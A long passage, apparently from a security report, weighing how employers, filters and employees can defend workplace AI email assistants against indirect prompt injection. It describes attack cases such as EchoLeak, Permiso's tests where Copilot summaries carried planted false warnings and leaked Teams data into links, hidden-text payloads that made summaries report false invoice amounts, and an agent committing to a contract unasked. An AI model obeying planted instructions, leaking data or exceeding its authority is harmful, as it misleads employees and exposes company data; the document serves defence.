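An instruction in plain, visible text is even harder to filter, because there is nothing to strip. EchoLeak's businesslike wording got past Microsoft's classifier. A gateway filter must also decide before the employee has asked the assistant anything. Suppose an email asks the recipient to send the current price list to an outside address. This may be a proper request to a salesperson, but it becomes suspicious when the employee has asked only for a summary and the assistant starts to send the file. A check inside the assistant can compare the action with the employee's request, but the gateway has only the email.

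Attackers can also target the filter. Defender uses a language model to help classify messages, and that model has to process the attacker's text. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report that almost all the injections their firm, Sublime Security, has seen in real attacks try to make AI security tools label a message harmless. This is a good reason not to rely on one model for filtering. In the phishing campaign with invisible characters, Microsoft says measures that did not depend on detecting those characters, such as checks on the sender and links, flagged more than 99 per cent of the messages.

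### Harmless mail in quarantine

A stricter filter will hold more legitimate mail. Barracuda recommends looking for language that tells a model to override its instructions, but a customer might use similar words to say that a new order replaces all earlier instructions. A security newsletter may quote a real injection to explain it. Defender quarantines these messages under a high-confidence verdict, so an employee may not know that one is missing, and an administrator has 15 days by default to find it.

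Microsoft advises administrators to report the filter's mistakes and, where necessary, to add exceptions to a list of allowed senders and content. An exception lets the missing mail through but can weaken the filter. If a company exempts a supplier because Defender keeps holding its invoices, an attacker who takes over that supplier's account may be able to use the exemption to get malicious messages through.

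### Paying for protection

Microsoft sells both Copilot and Defender, and only customers with Plan 2 get the new protection. A critic can argue that Microsoft is charging customers to fix its own product, since the weakness lies in how Copilot treats the mail it retrieves.

Microsoft would reply that Copilot has its own protection, which Nakibly describes as built into the product. Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak for every customer, whatever their licence. Defender's filter is an extra layer that also protects other companies' assistants reading the same mailbox, and Microsoft has no duty to provide it for free.

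The reply is convincing for known flaws but weaker for attacks that Copilot's built-in protection misses, as it did in EchoLeak and ReLeak. Against those attacks, a customer without Plan 2 has one fewer chance to stop the message, although it uses the same Copilot and faces the same attackers. Microsoft also earns more if customers see the filter as necessary, which gives it less commercial reason to make Copilot safe without one. Nothing in the public record shows that this incentive has influenced its engineering.

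The outside firms, Proofpoint, Mimecast, Barracuda and Check Point, have a similar interest because they all sell the kind of protection they recommend. Their technical observations can still be sound, and some make their products harder to sell. Mimecast argues that most of what security teams now call prompt injection is older filter evasion, and Barracuda concedes that no single control would stop every variation. Barracuda also did not say how widespread the phishing campaign it described was, so the example shows what such an email can contain but not how much a company should spend to stop it.

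## The case for limiting what the assistant can reach and do

The case for making the deploying organisation responsible starts from the fact that some planted instructions will get past both the maker's safeguards and the mail filter. The damage from a successful injection depends on what the assistant can open and do, and the employer decides much of that. Microsoft does not know which of a customer's folders hold payroll data, or whether the accounts team needs an assistant that can send email.

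David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggests estimating that cost by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the assistant can use, then asking what the worst result would be. An employer can do this before turning anything on. David C writes that if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

### The lethal trifecta

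The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a simple test for the risk of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away

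Indirect prompt injection can steal data only if the assistant can read outsiders' text, access confidential data and send information out. If it reads strangers' mail and confidential files but cannot send anything out, it cannot leak what it reads. If it never sees an outsider's text, the attacker cannot give it an instruction. This protection is deterministic, provided that the assistant really lacks one of the three abilities.

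A mailbox gives an assistant the first two abilities, because it holds private correspondence and accepts messages from anyone. An assistant that reads mail therefore becomes dangerous once it can also send data out, and Willison counts loading an image or showing a clickable link as ways of doing so.

The pattern extends beyond Copilot. Willison lists cases from 2023 and 2024 in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS, among others. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route that let data out. They cannot do the same for customers who combine tools from different suppliers, for example through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to other software. The argument for the employer's responsibility is strongest here, because one tool may read private files, another may post to a public site, and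 neither supplier controls the combination.

The trifecta tests only for data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete a file, alter a record or give an employee a false answer.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test and covers some of those other harms. It gives each property a letter:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
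- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a supplier's record. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session, which begins with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work unless a person approves its actions or the developer provides another reliable check.

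Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives spam telling it to forward the user's private mail. If the bot can't process untrusted input (A), it reads only messages from trusted senders and never sees the spam. If it can't access sensitive data (B), it has no private mail to forward. If it can't send email freely (C), it can write only to trusted recipients or must wait until a person has checked the draft.

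The rule still allows the assistant to give a false answer, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome. If a clerk is about to pay an invoice, though, a false answer may cost the organisation the whole payment. Meta also warns that users may approve actions blindly, and that the rule does not replace least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs.

Memory is a further difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes how an assistant can save misleading content from a document and act on it long afterwards. The later session may contain no outside email but still rely on something the attacker wrote. An employer applying the rule should therefore treat the assistant's stored memory as untrustworthy input if outside text can get into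 it.

### Over-shared files

Copilot can open whatever the employee can, so its reach depends first on the company's file permissions. A file is over-shared when more people have access to it than need it. For example, a manager might share a folder with the whole company for a short project and forget to withdraw access. Few employees would find that folder on their own, but an assistant searches everything the employee may open, and an attacker can plant an instruction for it to look for salaries.

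Organisations can fix this by checking who can open sensitive folders and removing access for anyone who doesn't need it. Microsoft treats fine-grained permissions as a deterministic defence. Tighter permissions also limit what a thief can take with a stolen password, so they are worth having even if nobody attempts an injection.

Permissions need regular review. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026), joint guidance from government agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent, an AI system that plans and acts without continuous human intervention. A company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look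 normal because a trusted agent took each action.

Even correct permissions can be too broad for a particular task. A finance director has good reason to open the payroll, so the director's assistant can open it too, even when asked only to summarise the morning's email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the task. David C goes further and endorses a principle from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger cannot open the payroll, so the assistant could not open it while reading a stranger's email. An employer can apply either idea only if the product supports it.

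### Labels and data-loss rules

Sensitivity labels and Purview's data-loss rules can restrict the assistant's access without restricting the employee's. If a rule covers the payroll file's label, the finance director can still open the file, but Copilot will not summarise it, even when an attacker has planted an instruction to do so.

The director also loses Copilot's help with every file the rule covers, which may include the long documents where a summary would save the most time. And if a colleague copies the salary figures into an unlabelled document, Copilot can use them again.

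Microsoft describes these rules only for Copilot. A company that connects another vendor's assistant to the same files needs to check whether that assistant follows the labels.

### Connectors and outside recipients

A connector lets an assistant use another service, such as a customer database. OpenAI advises companies to treat each connector as giving the assistant more power and to keep a list of the approved ones. Approving a service should not mean approving everything the assistant could do with it, because searching support tickets carries less risk than changing them. An update may also add the ability to write or send to a connector that was read-only when the company approved it. OpenAI recommends keeping these new abilities off until their owner has reviewed them, and testing connectors both together and separately.

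Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) explains how the small developer limited what an assistant can do through its connector for Proton's email service. In the connector's middle setting, the assistant can file and label mail and write drafts, but it has no tool for sending them. Considus removed the tool instead of having the software refuse to use it, because a refusal becomes part of the conversation, where an attacker can argue against it through injected text.

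When the owner does allow sending, a fixed rule limits the assistant to addresses that have appeared in a message's sender, recipient or reply-to fields. The assistant may not write to an address that has appeared only in the body of an email or in an attachment. This blocks a planted instruction to forward invoices to an unfamiliar address. However, as Considus describes the rule, it would still allow a reply to the attacker, whose address is in the sender field of the malicious email.

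A company could instead let the assistant send mail only to colleagues. That would stop it from emailing data to an outsider, but the assistant could still send colleagues a phishing link in the employee's name.

### Separate assistants for outside mail and sensitive data

The joint guidance also recommends separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. For example, one assistant could read outside mail without access to company files, while another could read the files without access to outside mail.

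The weak point is the handover between the two assistants, because an instruction planted in an email may survive in the first assistant's summary and reach the second. The company can reduce that risk by letting only certain fields through, such as the invoice number, amount and account. A false account number would still pass, because it looks like a real one.

Meta describes a simpler arrangement with a single agent. The agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it gets access to them. Data can no longer leave, but the text the agent read online remains in the context and can still distort the answer.

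Copilot customers have a cruder option, which is a rule that stops Copilot from using external email. If the product allows different settings for different groups, a company could apply the rule to staff who handle its most sensitive files and leave it off for those who deal with suppliers all day.

### Logging and response

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a failed tool call may reveal it early. This should work best for a system a company has built for itself, because someone attacking Copilot can buy a subscription and practise where the victim has no logs.

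OpenAI's minimum record includes:

- who started the task, and which agent carried it out
- the relevant context, with sensitive content reduced or removed
- each tool action and its destination
- any approvals, and the result

Reducing the context protects privacy but can remove the evidence an investigator needs. In the invoice example, the most useful log entry would show that the assistant had retrieved the attacker's email before it answered. The joint guidance recommends recording what information an agent retrieved and preventing agents from writing to their own logs.

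OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Stopping the agent and withdrawing its access are separate jobs, because another service may still accept the agent's access token after staff end a task, and work already under way may continue after they cancel a credential. OpenAI recommends practising both before giving agents broad autonomy. A good response can limit further loss, but it cannot take back data that an attacker already has.

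### The invoice email in three configurations

The table applies the Rule of Two to the attacker's email about new bank details. In each row, the assistant has a different pair of properties.

| What the assistant has | Can company data leave? | Can the assistant change the bank details or pay? | Can the clerk get the wrong account number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company records and the payment system, but no outside mail (B and C) | Not through this email | Not because of this email | Not from the assistant, but the clerk may read the email |
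| Outside mail and company records, but no sending or changes without approval (A and B) | Only by an overlooked route or a mistaken approval | Only if someone approves it | Yes |
| The new email and a tool for replying, but no other mail, records or payment system (A and C) | Only what the email and the clerk's request contain | No | Yes |

Only the first configuration keeps the false number out of the assistant's answer, because the assistant takes the account from the company's supplier register. But the clerk can no longer ask the assistant what a supplier wrote about a late delivery. This configuration also depends on the register being correct. If a colleague has already copied the false number into the register, the assistant will repeat it.

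In the third configuration, an attacker can steal very little through the assistant, but the assistant also has no genuine account number to compare with the attacker's. Cutting its access to company records protects those records but makes the clerk rely more on the email.

The second configuration is probably the most useful in an accounts office, but it does not catch the false answer, so another control has to. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means the payment system.

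Limiting payees and amounts is not enough, as OpenAI's invoice example shows. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. The example involves no attacker, but the agent would need approval for such a commitment with or without one.

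### What official guidance asks of employers

Under the joint guidance, organisations should never give agentic AI broad or unrestricted access, and should use it only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that handles the personnel department's mail. The guidance is mainly about systems that act on their own, so it applies less clearly to an assistant that only answers questions.

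The agencies' advice divides responsibility by stage. The advice on design is mainly for developers, and the advice on development is for developers and vendors. Vendors and operators share responsibility for deployment and operation, which include monitoring and restricting privileges. An employer that runs an assistant counts as an operator, so it shares responsibility with the assistant's maker.

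The NCSC's own advice puts more emphasis on the employer. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that teams should decide before deployment who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the NCSC also wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets.

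In August 2026 the NCSC added interim advice, which formal guidance will replace. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC warns organisations against relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends giving agents only the resources their task requires and blocking network connections by default where possible. Each agent should have its own identity, and the organisation should be able to halt it immediately. DIGIT notes that the advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for agents. A company that only turns on Copilot cannot set the network rules on Microsoft's servers.

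NIST has been less direct. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports what companies and others told the agency about agent security. Respondents widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The document sets no requirements and so makes nobody responsible. NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt security controls to AI systems. According to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST planned to publish the first draft in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

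OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, puts prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language model applications. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites OWASP's separate list for agents, which warns about tool misuse and unsafe autonomy. The joint guidance recommends OWASP's work to vendors and operators planning a deployment. An employer can use the lists to check for risks it has overlooked, but they do not specify who should deal with each one.

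### How much usefulness the limits cost

One objection is that an assistant without access to mail and files loses most of its use. Meta's Email-Bot needs all three properties to read new mail, consult old messages and send replies by itself. Anthropic argues that if a person must approve every action, much of the efficiency is lost and the person might as well do the task themselves. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument because it sells agents, but the point holds for any employer that bought an assistant to save time.

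OpenAI warns that strict controls may also push employees towards "less governed alternatives" if they make legitimate work difficult. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, reports the NCSC's concern that unapproved AI tools can expose company data. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account has bypassed the company's restrictions on its own assistant, and the company may have no record of it.

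This is a good argument against applying the same limits to everyone. The accounts clerk needs suppliers' emails and the supplier register, but doesn't need an assistant that can open board papers or send mail unsupervised. A press officer may need outside mail and a way to reply, but few confidential files. OpenAI suggests starting with a narrow purpose and expanding access as evidence builds that the limits work. The objection remains strong for someone like a sales director, who may need confidential prices, customers' emails and quick replies in the same hour. For that job, the company has to choose between slower work and a greater risk of data theft.

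### What customers cannot inspect or change

An employer can also be wrong about which properties its assistant has. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, identifies EchoLeak as another instance of the trifecta, but a customer who had given Copilot no tool for sending mail could have concluded that it had no way to send data out. Microsoft's documentation on the code sandbox could have misled a customer in the same way before ReLeak.

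OpenAI acknowledges in its guide that customers may not be able to see parts of an agent's infrastructure, and advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply. It also states that whoever deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This position benefits OpenAI because it sells agents, but OpenAI does assign some duties to the provider when the provider operates the platform, including securing the service and keeping each customer's data separate. The customer decides who may use the agent, what it can access and when it needs approval.

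That division is sensible where the customer has a real choice. It is less fair where the maker turns on a risky ability by default, provides no setting to turn it off, or does not clearly warn customers, who cannot restrict an outward route they do not know about.

Employers should therefore prioritise limits that still help when the maker has missed a route. Removing unnecessary access to payroll files would have reduced the possible loss from EchoLeak and ReLeak. Keeping outside mail away from Copilot would have stopped those attacks at the start, but it would also have made Copilot much less useful. Restricting email recipients would have stopped none of them, because the data left through images, files and program code.

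### How many organisations have these limits

No public survey appears to measure how many organisations have repaired over-shared files, written data-loss rules for their assistants or separated outside mail from sensitive data. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of surveyed organisations had experienced an AI prompt injection attack. Darktrace sells security products, and its figure does not show what those organisations had done to limit the damage. The official guidance depends on someone having the time and skill to review permissions, test connectors and read logs. In a small company with no security staff, the maker's default settings may determine what the assistant can reach.

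## The case for employees as a check, and how well people do it

Employees have information that neither the maker nor the mail filter can have. The accounts clerk in the invoice example knows they asked only for a list of payments, so they can see that an email to an outside address is not part of the job. They can also refuse to send a draft that contains something odd, or phone a supplier about new bank details, and a planted instruction cannot change what the supplier tells them.

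Users often become the last line of defence by default, according to *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). How well they protect against attacks depends on what the assistant shows them and how closely they look at it.

### What approval steps show the user

An approval step makes the assistant wait for the user's permission before it takes an action. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, the employee can read the whole draft before sending it. Agents that take many actions usually show a short request for each one instead.

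*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a request for approval describe the action in plain language, for example by naming an email's recipient and the attached report. The request should also show how hard the action is to undo and why the agent proposed it. The user should be able to approve, reject or edit the action, and the agent should wait if the user does not respond.

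Many products show less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes requests in ChatGPT Actions that give no context. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and Microsoft's Agent Framework explain why an action may be risky. But the most common request in current products is a single line containing the raw command, which a programmer may understand but an accounts clerk probably would not.

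Some tools let users reduce the number of approval requests. The coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve one action or grant permission for a whole session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). The broader permission saves time, but it could also cover an action that a planted instruction triggers later.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that often the only alternative to repeated approval was to have a second AI model review the actions, and users may have little or no control over that model. In an October 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action.

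### Permiso's tests of Copilot's email summaries

An approval step does not help when the attack is in the answer, as it was in Permiso's tests of Copilot, published in March 2026. The tests covered three places where an employee can get an email summarised: the Summarize button in Outlook, the Copilot chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams.

The researchers first added a blunt instruction to an email, and Copilot refused to summarise it. They then tried longer emails that read like ordinary business mail. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction or refused to answer, but followed it in some email programs. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to give a normal summary with the attacker's text added.

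Permiso did not publish how many attempts it made, so its results rank the three versions but do not give a success rate for any of them. Microsoft finished repairing the affected versions 47 days after Permiso's report. Until then, an employee who had seen Outlook refuse a suspicious email might reasonably have assumed that Teams would refuse it too.

Permiso says the false warning is convincing because the summary panel makes it look more credible than it does in the email. The warning is a stranger's text at the bottom of a message, but the panel presents it in Copilot's layout and tone, so it looks like a notice from Microsoft. Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with the discovery, told Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, that the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's window.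 This is plausible, but Permiso did not compare employees' reactions to the warning in the email and in the panel.

In some of the test attempts, Copilot looked up recent Teams messages and put their content into a link in the summary. The data would have leaked only if the employee clicked the link, so a sceptical employee could have prevented it.

### False amounts and dates

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney, working for the security firm Forcepoint, tested a kind of deception that is harder to notice than a false warning. The test used a simple Outlook add-in that summarised emails with one of Anthropic's smaller models. Gibney ran it ten times on a clean email about an invoice and ten times on a copy with a hidden instruction. The two emails looked almost identical to a human reader.

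All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date and an invoice amount more than five times the real one. They also left out the real deadline, which all ten summaries of the clean email had included. None mentioned that the email contained conflicting information.

Gibney deliberately left out the recommended safeguards, so the result does not show how often Copilot or Gemini would make the same mistake. The model was also on its least random setting, so ten runs on one email are closer to one result repeated than to ten independent successes. The experiment does show that a successful attack may leave little for the reader to notice. An employee could have found the true amount by opening the email, but nothing in the summary gave them a reason to.

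In a follow-up, Forcepoint used a fake email thread with no hidden text and no commands to the AI. 三村 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, that false amounts and dates could still reach the summary in a test of 60 runs under six conditions. Opening the email is a weaker check against this version, because the false amount is visible there too. The employee would have to compare it with something outside the email, such as the original order.

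### Do people notice a manipulated assistant?

Li and colleagues ran the largest published experiment on this question. Each of 303 people used an AI assistant for three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, while the researchers secretly manipulated the assistant. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

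Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something and 2.7 per cent correctly identified the problem. Before the tasks, about three quarters of all participants had said they often checked an AI's output. One participant said they trusted the AI to get the logic right and looked only for simple errors.

A warning that interrupted the task raised the share of people who noticed something to 25 per cent. It worked best where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent, but in the email task, where the assistant leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted it, the share rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent.

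These figures probably overstate how well the warning works. In the experiment, it appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious, whereas a real product would first have to detect the manipulation. Li and colleagues also give inconsistent sizes for the groups that saw each warning, so the exact differences between the groups are uncertain. The participants were paid volunteers who faced no consequences, so employees handling their own company's money might look more carefully.

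A wrong AI verdict can mislead even experienced professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which 167 security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. When the AI wrongly called a malicious email safe, 46 per cent of those who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 per cent of those working without it. The trial concerned phishing, and its AI made planned mistakes instead of obeying an attacker, but the analysts, like employees checking a compromised assistant, had to notice when the AI was wrong.

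The opposite mistake had much less effect. When the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent of the analysts who saw the verdict misjudged the email, compared with 48 per cent without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. This suggests that false reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm. The clerk in the invoice example gets false reassurance, because the assistant presents a new account as the supplier's usual one.

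Experiments with assistants designed to manipulate people gave similar results. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 79 to 87 per cent of people who used manipulative assistants for financial decisions found them helpful, not far below the 97.5 per cent for a neutral assistant. Between 13 and 29 per cent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Those assistants had to influence a choice through conversation, which gives people more clues than one false number in a summary.

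### What awareness training teaches

Underhill recommends teaching employees to treat an AI summary as an interpretation of a message, not an authoritative notice from the system. Underhill also recommends practice attacks that use AI-related phishing and prompt injection. A sensible lesson for Copilot users would be that a security alert inside an email summary may have come from the email's sender.

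No published trial appears to test whether this training reduces successful attacks on workplace assistants. The closest is a study by Li and colleagues, in which more than 90 per cent of participants who had seen one of the two stronger warnings and noticed the manipulation said they would be more cautious in future. But this figure measures intentions immediately afterwards, and the participants who noticed were already more sceptical than the rest.

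Research on ordinary phishing suggests that teaching people to look for suspicious wording is becoming less useful. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated targeted phishing emails written by a language model as less suspicious, on average, than harmless emails. A comparison group that saw real phishing emails could tell them from the harmless ones. A planted instruction that resembles routine business mail would also be hard to spot.

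Teaching employees to distrust every AI answer would also deprive them of much of the help a good tool gives. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people who relied more on a tool for detecting phishing websites were better at avoiding those sites. Employees therefore need to know which answers to check and where to check them.

### How often people approve requests

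The best figures on approval come from coding agents. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about one command.

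Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because more than four in five testers who saw the command early approved it.

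Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Even so, real users often give up the chance to refuse. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. According to The Decoder, new users automatically approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users grant more freedom as they gain experience.

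*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the action would do, with some reports in both groups. The agents were programmers' tools, and neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have published comparable figures for employees using Copilot or Gemini.

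People without a software background did much better when they could understand the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The study did not test prompt injection, because the agent chose these actions itself, but the user faced a similar decision.

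Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary ones. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. Participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport 88 per cent of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21 per cent.

The gap between 60 and 13.6 per cent does not measure how much plain language helps, because the tasks and participants also differed, but it does show that a low refusal rate is not inevitable. Cutting the number of requests was not enough to make people refuse more. Another group in Yan's study set its own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet it approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it was asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve each action.

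### Reviewing a draft before it goes out

Doctors who send AI-drafted messages to patients have a task similar to that of an employee checking an assistant's email draft. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design). The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

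Other medical evidence is more encouraging. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4 per cent of the AI drafts they were offered. This shows that people can decline a draft, though they may have done so because it was unhelpful rather than because they had found a mistake. In a small emergency department study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed a description of treatment that had never taken place, and the least experienced physician left it in.

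*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that omissions are harder to find, because the reviewer has to realise what is missing. An employee reviewing a draft email has a good chance of noticing an unexpected attachment or an unfamiliar recipient, but less chance of noticing that the assistant has left out a supplier's deadline.

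### Leaks before approval and summaries nobody checks

Approval cannot stop a zero-click leak such as EchoLeak, which happens without any request for the employee to refuse.

Employees ask for summaries to avoid reading the originals, so a rule to compare every summary with its source would remove most of the time saved, and few people would follow it for long. An organisation can reasonably ask staff to open the source before they act on an amount, a deadline or an account number, but it should expect them to rely on most other summaries as written.

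For the same reason, it is unfair to treat an employee's approval as proof of informed consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. When an assistant asks an employee to approve a hundred similar requests, one of them harmful, its maker has given the employee a task that most of Anthropic's paid testers failed.

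### Confirming changed bank details

The case for employees is much stronger for a few high-stakes checks, such as confirming a supplier's new bank details. Suppliers seldom change banks, so the request to check would not become routine. To check, the clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file, so they do not have to judge whether an email or a summary looks genuine.

Many organisations do not independently verify payment requests and account changes. According to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that criminals often target small businesses because they rely on trust and email for these approvals. An AI assistant makes this riskier because the employee approving a request may no longer see the email containing it.

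No controlled study seems to measure how often a phone call catches this kind of fraud. The main argument for calling is that the supplier knows the right answer and the attacker's email cannot affect the call. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its own product review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its automated check did far better than its testers.

A clerk trained to phone about new account details will do so only if they know the account has changed. In the invoice example, the assistant's answer hides the change, so the clerk would see no reason to call. A system that holds payments to any new account would give them a reason. Only the employer can set up that hold and give the clerk time to call when a manager wants the invoice paid today.

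## How often real attacks have been seen

How much a company should spend on filters, tighter permissions and phone checks depends partly on how often attackers send planted instructions and how often those instructions work. Public reports give very different impressions, largely because they run together four counts:

- attempts: messages or pages that contain a planted instruction
- deliveries: attempts that get past the filters to a place where an assistant can read them
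- compliance: cases in which an assistant does what the instruction asks
- losses: money or data that an organisation loses as a result

Most of the published figures count attempts, or things that look like attempts.

### Microsoft's count of attempts

Touil reported on 26 November 2026 that Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 had caught almost 10,000 email injection attempts in four weeks, or about 350 a day across all customers whose subscriptions include the protection.

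The number is tiny compared with the other malicious mail Microsoft sees. According to Paubox, Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, four weeks would bring about 2.6 billion, or roughly 260,000 phishing emails for every injection attempt. The two figures come from different periods and probably cover different customers, so the ratio is only a guide to scale. The attempts would be an even smaller share of all the mail Microsoft scans.

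The rarity of real attacks is only somewhat reassuring, because EchoLeak needed just one email. An attacker who wants one company's contracts has no reason to email thousands of other companies.

Defender's email total excludes injections that it mistook for ordinary mail, as well as instructions in shared files. It may include some harmless messages, such as a newsletter quoting an injection. The total also does not show whether Defender caught thousands of separate attacks or one campaign sent to thousands of mailboxes. Most of these messages probably never reached an assistant, because Defender quarantines the detections it is most confident about.

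Four weeks is too short a period to show a trend. Phishing that led to Tycoon2FA, a criminal phishing service, rose 44 per cent in February 2026 and fell 15 per cent in March, mainly because Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the service. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of September. If criminals add planted instructions to a steady share of their phishing, the number of attempts will rise whenever phishing does, even if their interest in AI assistants has not grown.

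### The spike in invisible characters

Microsoft learned how misleading such counts can be while developing Defender's protection. Its researchers had a signature (a search rule) for invisible characters that also appear in flag emojis. After excluding the flags, they treated the remaining hits, most of them harmless, as a baseline and expected any spike to mean that attackers had begun to abuse the characters.

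The daily total jumped from about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February.

The cause was the phishing campaign that used the characters to hide words from filters. The sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI assistant. The emails offered business loans and credit, and broke up words such as "funding". About 96 per cent of the flagged volume fitted this pattern. On the first day the senders used 148 finance-themed domains, and they sent most of the mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service. IRONSCALES, another email security firm, describes a phishing email of the same kind and also treats it as an attempt to get past filters.

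The dates of the spike are also a poor guide to the attack, because the signature measured only how long one group of senders used invisible characters. The high volume lasted until 15 May, with almost nothing at weekends. The security firm Fortra had documented the wider campaign before the senders adopted these characters, and the campaign continued after they dropped them.

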